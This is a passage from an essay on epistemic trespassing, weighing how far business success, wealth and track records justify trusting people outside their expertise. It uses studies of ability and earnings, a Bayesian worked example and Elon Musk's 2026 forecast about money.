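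Mars goes further and proposes that experts can do worse than beginners in a field that looks like their own, because familiar words and patterns lead them to a familiar answer. The boy who added the sheep and goats shows how this might happen. However, Mars's paper is theoretical and contains no new data, so it is unclear how often this happens to real experts.

### When is it reasonable to cross into another field?

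Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their looking into those questions. They can learn the other field properly, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. They can also answer only the part of the question that belongs to their own field, or work with someone who knows the other one. He suspects that most important questions require some trespassing into other fields, and suggests that "we should never trespass alone".

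This is stricter than Charlie Munger's advice to learn the main ideas of many disciplines. The main ideas of economics might help Munger ask good questions about a single-payer health system, but to be confident in the answers, he would also need to know how such systems have worked in practice.

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that a good account must explain what is wrong even when trespassers, like Pauling, never admit that they are trespassing. DiPaolo thinks trespassers do wrong by abusing their authority as experts and neglecting how vulnerable non-experts are to it. On this view, Pauling's main fault was what he did to people who trusted him with their health. It also seems to follow that an investor does less wrong by commenting on vaccines at a dinner party, where friends can argue with him, than on television.

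*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that a disclaimer such as "I'm no doctor, but" isn't enough in court, and that a witness who has been introduced as an expert must avoid subjects outside their expertise altogether. That rule would be too strict outside a courtroom, but a disclaimer may not do much to reduce the influence of a famous name there either.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that, more often than most philosophers think, people can have the skills and evidence to judge a question outside their field. But those people must also know whose opinions to take seriously, and how seriously to take them. So a businessman who has read the research on school reform could be entitled to his own view, provided he gives a lot of weight to what education researchers think.

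A ban on trespassing also risks protecting specialists from criticism. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields, and asks who decides where those fields begin and end. The question is a good one, but the reading is unfair to Ballantyne, who wants people to cross into other fields with help.

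*How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* complains that kidney specialists chaired a guideline panel on breast screening in 2011 and 2018, and that the panel included no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. It treats this as a sign that the specialists were trespassing on another field. But whether screening saves lives is partly a question about how to interpret clinical trials, and a kidney specialist may be very good at that. Radiologists know far more about the scans, but they also earn money from them. The panel would probably have been better with both, and a rule that only radiologists may speak would have made it worse.

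### Are rich people cleverer in general?

The best argument for listening to rich people on every subject is that getting rich takes intelligence, which is useful in almost every field. If so, a fortune would be some evidence of good judgement about, say, medicine, even if nothing the person learned in business applied there.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, tested part of this argument. They compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on a compulsory military test, taken as teenagers, with their later wages. Better-paid men had clearly higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like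 this, because family background and early luck can help moderately able men into the best-paid jobs.

The study covers only men in one country, and the top 1% is only about 590 people. The test measured cognitive ability but not drive, creativity or social skill. A more serious limit for judging investors is that the study measured wages and not wealth, so a man whose company made him a billionaire would count as a modest earner if he paid himself a modest salary.

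Data from neighbouring countries show no levelling off. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used very similar records for 336,000 Finnish men and found that average scores rose fastest near the top of the earnings range. Of the highest-earning 1%, 29% had the top mark on a nine-point scale. Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different. According to Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), Terviö and two colleagues then found the same pattern in Norway. The Finnish figures include income from running a business, but they don't include increases in the value of someone's shares either.

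The studies differ more on the shape of the curve than on how clever the top earners are. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, close to the level where the Swedish scores flattened out. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen top earner in Finland would outscore a man with median earnings nearly four times in five.

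Highly paid people do tend to be cleverer than others, which is a real advantage. But a listener can usually turn to a specialist instead, such as a doctor on a medical question. In the Swedish data, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023). Ability scores levelled off among the most prestigious jobs much as they did among the best paid. So the doctor is probably about as clever as the top earner and knows a lot more about medicine.

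Pay can also rise without any change in ability. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* used similar Swedish test scores to study the extraordinary growth of wages in finance, and found no sign that workers there had become more talented, either on average or at the top. A banker's income may therefore reflect his industry as much as his ability.

### Does skill at forecasting carry over?

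Some habits of good forecasting should help with any subject. Kahneman and Klein give the example of guessing the final university grades of Julie, who could read fluently when she was four. The best guess is fairly close to average, because early reading is only weakly related to later grades, but most people guess a grade as impressive as her reading. If Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average and the correlation was 0.2, her expected grade would be only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Someone who has learned to make this correction can also apply it to a company that has just had a brilliant year or a minister who has just had a terrible one.

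Consistency is another habit that doesn't depend on the subject. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a simple formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people give different answers to the same case on different days. A person who weighs similar evidence the same way each time should have an advantage wherever the evidence is noisy.

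Habits like these may explain part of the success of superforecasters, who can hardly be specialists in every country they make predictions about. But they still need to know something about the subject. In Todd's comparison they did worse than the leaders of AI companies, who could see what their own systems could do. A forecaster without that knowledge could sensibly have assumed that progress would continue at its usual pace, and would have underestimated how fast AI improved.

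So forecasting is probably a more general skill than picking shares, but an investor can get rich without much of it, like the man who bet on a crash every year. If an investor's predictions about elections, inflation and wars have all been well calibrated, that is a reason to listen to her prediction about a new subject, whether she is rich or poor.

### Investors and COVID-19

Some technology investors warned early about COVID-19, while others wrongly expected it to fade. Investing in startups could have helped the first group, because it teaches people to take small numbers seriously when they keep doubling. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, there will be about 100,000 cases after a month. An investor who has watched a company's user count grow this way might see the danger sooner than someone who looks only at today's total. Similarly, the boys with the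 BB guns did well because the same principle applied at the new depth.

But the arithmetic doesn't show how long the doubling will last. If it slows to once every six days, 100 cases become 3,200 in a month instead of 100,000. Whether it slows depends on how the virus spreads and how people respond to it, which nobody learns from startups. Investors have also seen many products grow fast for a few weeks and then collapse, so the same experience could lead another investor to expect the outbreak to fade.

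A listener in early 2020 could not have used wealth or business success to choose between the two groups, since both had them. Some of the investors who gave the warning may have had unusual insight, but one correct warning about a rare event is weak evidence of it, for the reasons Denrell and Fang give. It would help to know how many earlier outbreaks had alarmed the same investors.

Being right about the danger also didn't qualify anyone to say what governments should do. As *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out, even an expert on how viruses evolve usually isn't competent to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. That question also involves jobs, schooling and how much freedom people should give up to protect others. When epidemiologists disagreed, outsiders were poorly placed to judge who was right. *Epistemic responsibility in the face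 of a pandemic* argues that experts in other subjects can usually grasp only the big picture.

Doctors also overstepped their expertise. The article on breast screening gives the examples of Scott Atlas, a specialist in brain imaging who advised Donald Trump on COVID-19, and Mehmet Oz, a heart surgeon and television host who challenged the infectious-disease expert Anthony Fauci to debate him "doctor to doctor". An audience would probably find this harder to notice in Atlas and Oz than in an investor, because both men were doctors talking about a medical subject.

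### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's authority comes from scientific research that helped create modern AI, not from wealth. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, argues in *Fool's Expertise* (The Observation Deck, 2026) that the forecast behind this advice failed because Hinton didn't know what radiologists do. Interpreting images is only part of their work, so a machine that reads scans faster gives them more time for the rest.

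This diagnosis is plausible. Hinton's own field covered how well a computer would read scans, but whether hospitals would still need radiologists was a hybridized question, and he had expertise in only one of the fields it involved. The forecast's failure doesn't prove that this was the cause, though, because Hinton could also have been too optimistic about the technology, as experts often are about their own inventions. In that case, knowing more about radiology would have helped him less.

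Cantrill uses the example to argue against people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. He says they should consult experts on viruses, nuclear weapons and computer security before describing how AI would use them, and Ballantyne would agree. But for the study Cantrill recommends, the research organisation RAND consulted 11 of its own experts on risk, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, and deliberately left out experts on AI because it wanted to avoid predicting how AI's abilities would develop. That is a reasonable way to find out what abilities an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe, but judging how likely a system is to gain them would require asking people like Hinton.

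## How much weight should a successful person's opinion get?

A listener who knows whom to ask about AI or an epidemic must still decide how far to believe the answer. Experts often contradict each other, and a listener who needs to ask them can't tell alone which of them is right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can help: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

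### Which of the five does a fortune supply?

A fortune provides part of a track record and very little other evidence of expertise. Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, but people who can't answer a question normally can't judge other people's answers to it. He answers that many questions become easy with time. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

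Business success can be checked to some extent, since anyone can see that a rocket has landed or that a shop is full of customers. But these results are evidence only about rockets and shops. A fortune also combines the results of every decision into one total, so it doesn't show which decisions were good.

Customers and investors who make a person rich are judging the car or share they buy, not the seller's views on medicine. The fortune is therefore not an appraisal of those views, though it may look like one.

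Money doesn't improve an argument either. Goldman points out that listeners who can't follow the details of a debate may still notice that one side answers every objection while the other can't. He treats this as a fallible sign of expertise, and warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. Founders who have spent years pitching to investors have had similar practice, so their smooth replies may not show expertise.

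Rich people attract followers, but agreement counts as extra evidence only if it is partly independent. When X believes a claim and Y then agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

If devoted followers accept 80% of a successful person's claims, whether true or false, their agreement is no evidence that a claim is true, however many of them repeat it. A critic who accepts 80% of the true claims but only 40% of the false ones is twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true, so the critic's agreement doubles the odds that it is.

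When a listener considers a speaker's interests, a fortune is more often a reason for caution, because its owner may gain from being believed. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies could have chosen to study their most promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap, but a listener would still want to know who funded a study.

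### Putting numbers on the two inferences

A person's success is a reason to believe them on a new subject only if both inferences hold, from success to skill and from skill to that subject, so their chances multiply. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a rich speaker is skilled, and a 25% chance that the skill, if it exists, carries over to the question at hand. If it does, the speaker gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and otherwise does no better than a coin flip. The chance that the speaker has useful skill is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, so the speaker's overall accuracy is:

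0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 50% = 52%

An undecided listener should therefore raise their confidence in the claim from 50% to 52% after hearing the speaker's view. A listener who started at 20% should move to about 21%.

The table changes the first two numbers and keeps the 70%.

| Speaker and question | Chance of skill | Chance that it carries over | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fortune, distant subject | 40% | 25% | 52% |
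| A long and excellent record, distant subject | 95% | 25% | 55% |
| A fortune, the speaker's own field | 40% | 90% | 57% |
| A long and excellent record, the speaker's own field | 95% | 90% | 67% |

When the subject is far from the speaker's field, becoming almost certain that they are skilled adds less than three points. Asking them about their own field adds more. Wealth also deserves more weight where skill makes a big difference. If skilled people were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the figure in the last row would be 84%. Someone who has opened 50 successful shops may well be right 90% of the time about the site for another.

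Now suppose the listener finds 40 yes-or-no forecasts that the same speaker made on similar subjects, and 28 of them were correct. This is how many times more probable that record is for a forecaster who is right 70% of the time than for a coin-flipper:

(0.7/0.5)^28 × (0.3/0.5)^12 ≈ 27

Based on the fortune alone, there was a 10% chance that the speaker had this ability. The 40 forecasts raise it to 75%, so the next similar forecast has about a 65% chance of being right. An undecided listener would have started at 50%, moved to 52% after learning of the fortune, and gained the other 13 percentage points from the forecasts.

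A scored record can mislead too. If only one commentator in 100 forecasts this well, the same 28 correct answers raise the chance that a commentator is skilled to only 21%, and the next forecast has a 54% chance of being right. About eight in every 1,000 coin-flippers would get at least 28 right, so a record is weaker evidence of skill if someone picked it as the best of many. The forecasts are also much weaker evidence if most of them repeat one prediction.

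### Seven questions to ask

A listener can seldom fill in these numbers with any precision, but can still ask the questions behind them:

1. What separate claims does the opinion contain?
2. Which of them has the speaker's own work taught them about?
3. How many other people tried the same thing, and how did they do?
4. How much of the speaker's success came from a rising market?
5. What dated forecasts has the speaker made, and how many came true?
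6. What does the speaker gain if people believe the opinion?
7. Is the argument any good?

The questions about rivals and the market test whether the speaker is skilled, so a listener can skip them if the opinion is entirely outside the speaker's field. A listener who knows the subject can start with the argument, preferably before finding out who made it.

### Will money matter in 2036?

In July 2026, Elon Musk told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036", as Arise TV reports. He reasoned that people want money only for goods and services, so they won't need it once AI and robots provide more of both than anyone could consume. Many people mocked him online. Vinod Khosla, founder of the venture firm Khosla Ventures, instead said he would "modify" the prediction by adding "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future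 got mocked*).

For Musk's forecast to come true, at least four things must happen. AI and robots must become able to do nearly all jobs, and companies must build enough of them by 2036. The output must then reach people who own no robots, and people must no longer need money for anything important. If each of these had a 60% chance once the ones before it had happened, the forecast would have a 13% chance.

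Musk was also less certain than the headline suggests. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of part of the interview, he called abundance "the most likely outcome" and made an exception for a third world war. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and he replied that the risk was "not zero".

Khosla's condition could mean two things. Lichtenberg thinks it is about sharing the benefits, which fits the essay Khosla linked to, where he warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. But in March, Fortune (2026) quoted Khosla calling politics "the single biggest danger to AI adoption" and citing a New York bill to ban AI from offering medical or legal advice. This suggests a second reading, in which the danger is that politicians will stop the abundance from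 arriving.

Musk's work has taught him a good deal about what machines can do and how to mass-produce them. Tesla is making humanoid robots, and his rocket company, SpaceX, also develops AI. Khosla has backed AI companies. Neither career teaches much about how a society distributes wealth, although Musk briefly ran an effort to cut the American federal bureaucracy. Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026) recommends separating Musk the entrepreneur from Musk the politician. That is a sensible start, but a forecast about money draws on both business and politics.

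Musk succeeded with both a car maker and a rocket company, which would be hard to explain by luck alone, even though many people have tried to build such companies and the public remembers few of those who failed. Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems before he became an investor, and Fortune describes his early investment in OpenAI. One great investment is weak evidence of skill, but having also built a successful company adds some more.

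According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, SpaceX reached a value of $2.6 trillion within days of its shares starting to trade in June 2026, but had dropped to $1.6 trillion by late July. Musk's judgement can't have changed much in six weeks, so the size of his fortune depends heavily on what other people will pay for shares in rockets and AI. Enthusiasm for AI probably raises the value of Khosla's investments too. An outsider would need many years of returns to estimate either man's alpha.

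### How have their earlier forecasts turned out?

Musk has made far more forecasts with deadlines than most people. The New York Times reviewed 15 years of his public statements and found 602 business goals with deadlines. NDTV reports that he met 19% of them on time and 35% late or never, while 33% were impossible to check and 13% were not yet due. Of the goals with a known outcome, he met about 35% on time.

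He does better at SpaceX if one allows for some delay. The Daily Beast reports that he completed 32% of roughly 150 goals there within a year of the target date, while 19% took longer or never happened. Counting only those two groups, he reached 63% of his goals no more than a year late.

Spencer Greenberg and Travis M. made a separate count in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, leaving out anything Musk could easily make come true. Of the 43 forecasts whose deadlines had passed, seven (16%) had come true on time. Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for a date with a 50% chance. If each forecast had an independent 50% chance, seven or fewer would come true only about once in 220,000 attempts, but many of the forecasts concern the same products and so are not independent.

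Greenberg and M. conclude that a new prediction from Musk shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. This doesn't quite follow, because a 16% hit rate could be good if the events were unlikely enough. They recognise this, but they didn't measure how difficult the forecasts were.

Only six of the 43 forecasts were about society, too few to show anything, and two of those came true. Musk's comments on inflation in 2022 are a little more informative. In August he said that the worst was over and that most of the materials in Tesla's cars would get cheaper, and American inflation had indeed peaked in June at 9.1%. Fortune (2022) reports that in September he warned that a major interest-rate rise "risks deflation". The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply, and inflation slowed, but prices as a whole kept rising. Musk could learn about metal prices from Tesla's purchases, but much less about how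 interest rates affect a whole economy. Two comments prove little, and a risk can be real even if nothing happens, but he also predicts deflation for the age of abundance.

The date of his money forecast has also moved. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as guessing that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough", which no result could prove wrong. A month later he predicted it would happen in less than 20 years, according to a second Fortune article (2025), and by July 2026 his forecast was ten years. Fast progress in AI may justify an earlier date, but his argument about money had hardly changed.

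Khosla has also given dates. Slides from Khosla Ventures (2025) give around 2030 as the date when AI "could" do about 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. That will be hard to score, because people can disagree about what an AI could do if it were allowed to. He also predicts that by 2040, $10,000 could buy more than a $100,000 income buys today, according to Fortune (2026). This forecast is much clearer and very bold, since prices would have to fall by about 15% a year for 14 years. It is also hard to reconcile with Musk's forecast, because people would still be paying for things four years after Musk expects money to stop mattering.

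### What do they gain, and is the argument any good?

Both men profit if people expect great things from AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, reports that Musk was already making the claim in the run-up to SpaceX's first public sale of shares. The Economist notes that his decision to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests".

Khosla's warning suits his interests as an investor in AI companies if he meant that politicians might block AI, but less so if he meant that the benefits might go mainly to the owners of robots. He also supports higher taxes on capital gains, which he would presumably have to pay. People deserve more credit for saying things that could cost them money.

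Anyone can examine Musk's argument without knowing much about AI. Its weak point is the idea that people use money only to get things that robots can make more of. Robots can build a million houses, but they can't put them all beside the same park, and someone must decide who gets the ones that are there. The robots will also need land, energy and metals, and a society without prices would need some other way to divide these resources between uses such as hospitals and holidays. Musk has described money as a database for allocating labour, but it also allocates scarce resources and places to live.

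His proposals don't fit the claim very well either. He suggests that governments should send people cheques, which would help only if money still bought things. He could reply that the cheques are for the years before 2036, or that money can lose most of its importance without disappearing, just as people in many cities pay for tap water but rarely think about its price. This weaker claim is easier to believe, at least for goods that robots can produce cheaply.

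One reply to Khosla's post objected that police officers, doctors and nurses won't work "for free". That misses the point, because Musk assumes that machines will do those jobs. Khosla raised a more serious problem, that producing enough for everyone doesn't mean everyone will get it. Beddoes had raised the same worry during the interview, according to the Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*. The point is just as good from her as from a billionaire. But Khosla's version of the prediction is harder to check than Musk's, because if money still matters in 2036, he can say that politics prevented the abundance.

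A listener could reasonably take both men seriously about what machines will be able to do, but add several years to the dates they predict. Their success should carry almost no weight on whether money will matter, and much less than the gaps in Musk's argument.

### Is this an ad hominem argument?

An ad hominem argument is the fallacy of rejecting a claim because of who made it. Asking about Musk's missed deadlines and his shares would be one if the listener concluded that money will matter in 2036 because Musk was wrong about self-driving cars.

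But a listener who can't judge an argument has to rely on the speaker, so facts about the speaker are evidence. Goldman gives the example of sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold removes your reason to accept his descriptions, but it doesn't show that they are false. In the same way, a listener who learns that a speaker's fortune was pure luck should go from 52% back to 50%, not to 40%. Only a record well below chance would be a reason to believe the opposite.

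The objection applies more strongly to how people are likely to use the seven questions. Someone who dislikes Musk can ask what he gains and stop there, and never ask the same about a speaker they admire. This is a real danger, since politics swayed people's judgements of skill in the coloured-shapes experiment. One safeguard is to imagine the same forecast coming from someone on one's own side and see whether the answers change.

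### Do the same doubts apply to academics and journalists?

Experts have biases too, and some philosophers think these go very deep. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts have much the same biases as novices, and that when the answer is uncertain, their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, or even than chance. This fairly describes long-range political forecasts, but it fits badly where experts have to pick one right answer from thousands of wrong ones. Doctors choosing medicines and engineers landing spacecraft on the moon do this repeatedly, which they couldn't do by guessing.

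Academics speaking about their own subject can usually offer more of Goldman's five kinds of evidence than an investor can. They publish their arguments, their rivals have reasons to look for mistakes, and they have credentials. Goldman argues that once some experts have proved themselves by results, it is reasonable to put some trust in the people they train and recommend. He also warns that a whole field can share a bias, such as a tendency to exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which makes agreement within the field much weaker evidence. An economist talking about vaccines has little of the evidence Goldman describes, and their opinion deserves no more weight than Khosla's would on the same subject.

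Doubts about academics also don't make investors more reliable. If an economist turned out to be right about some question 55% of the time instead of 70%, the rich speaker in the example would still be right only 52% of the time.

Journalists mostly report what other people have found, so a listener should count the original source once, however many outlets repeat it. NDTV and The Daily Beast both report that Musk met fewer than one in five of his goals on time, but both got this from the New York Times, so they count as one piece of evidence. Greenberg and M. did their own search and got a similar result, which adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent count would, because they probably scored some of the same statements.
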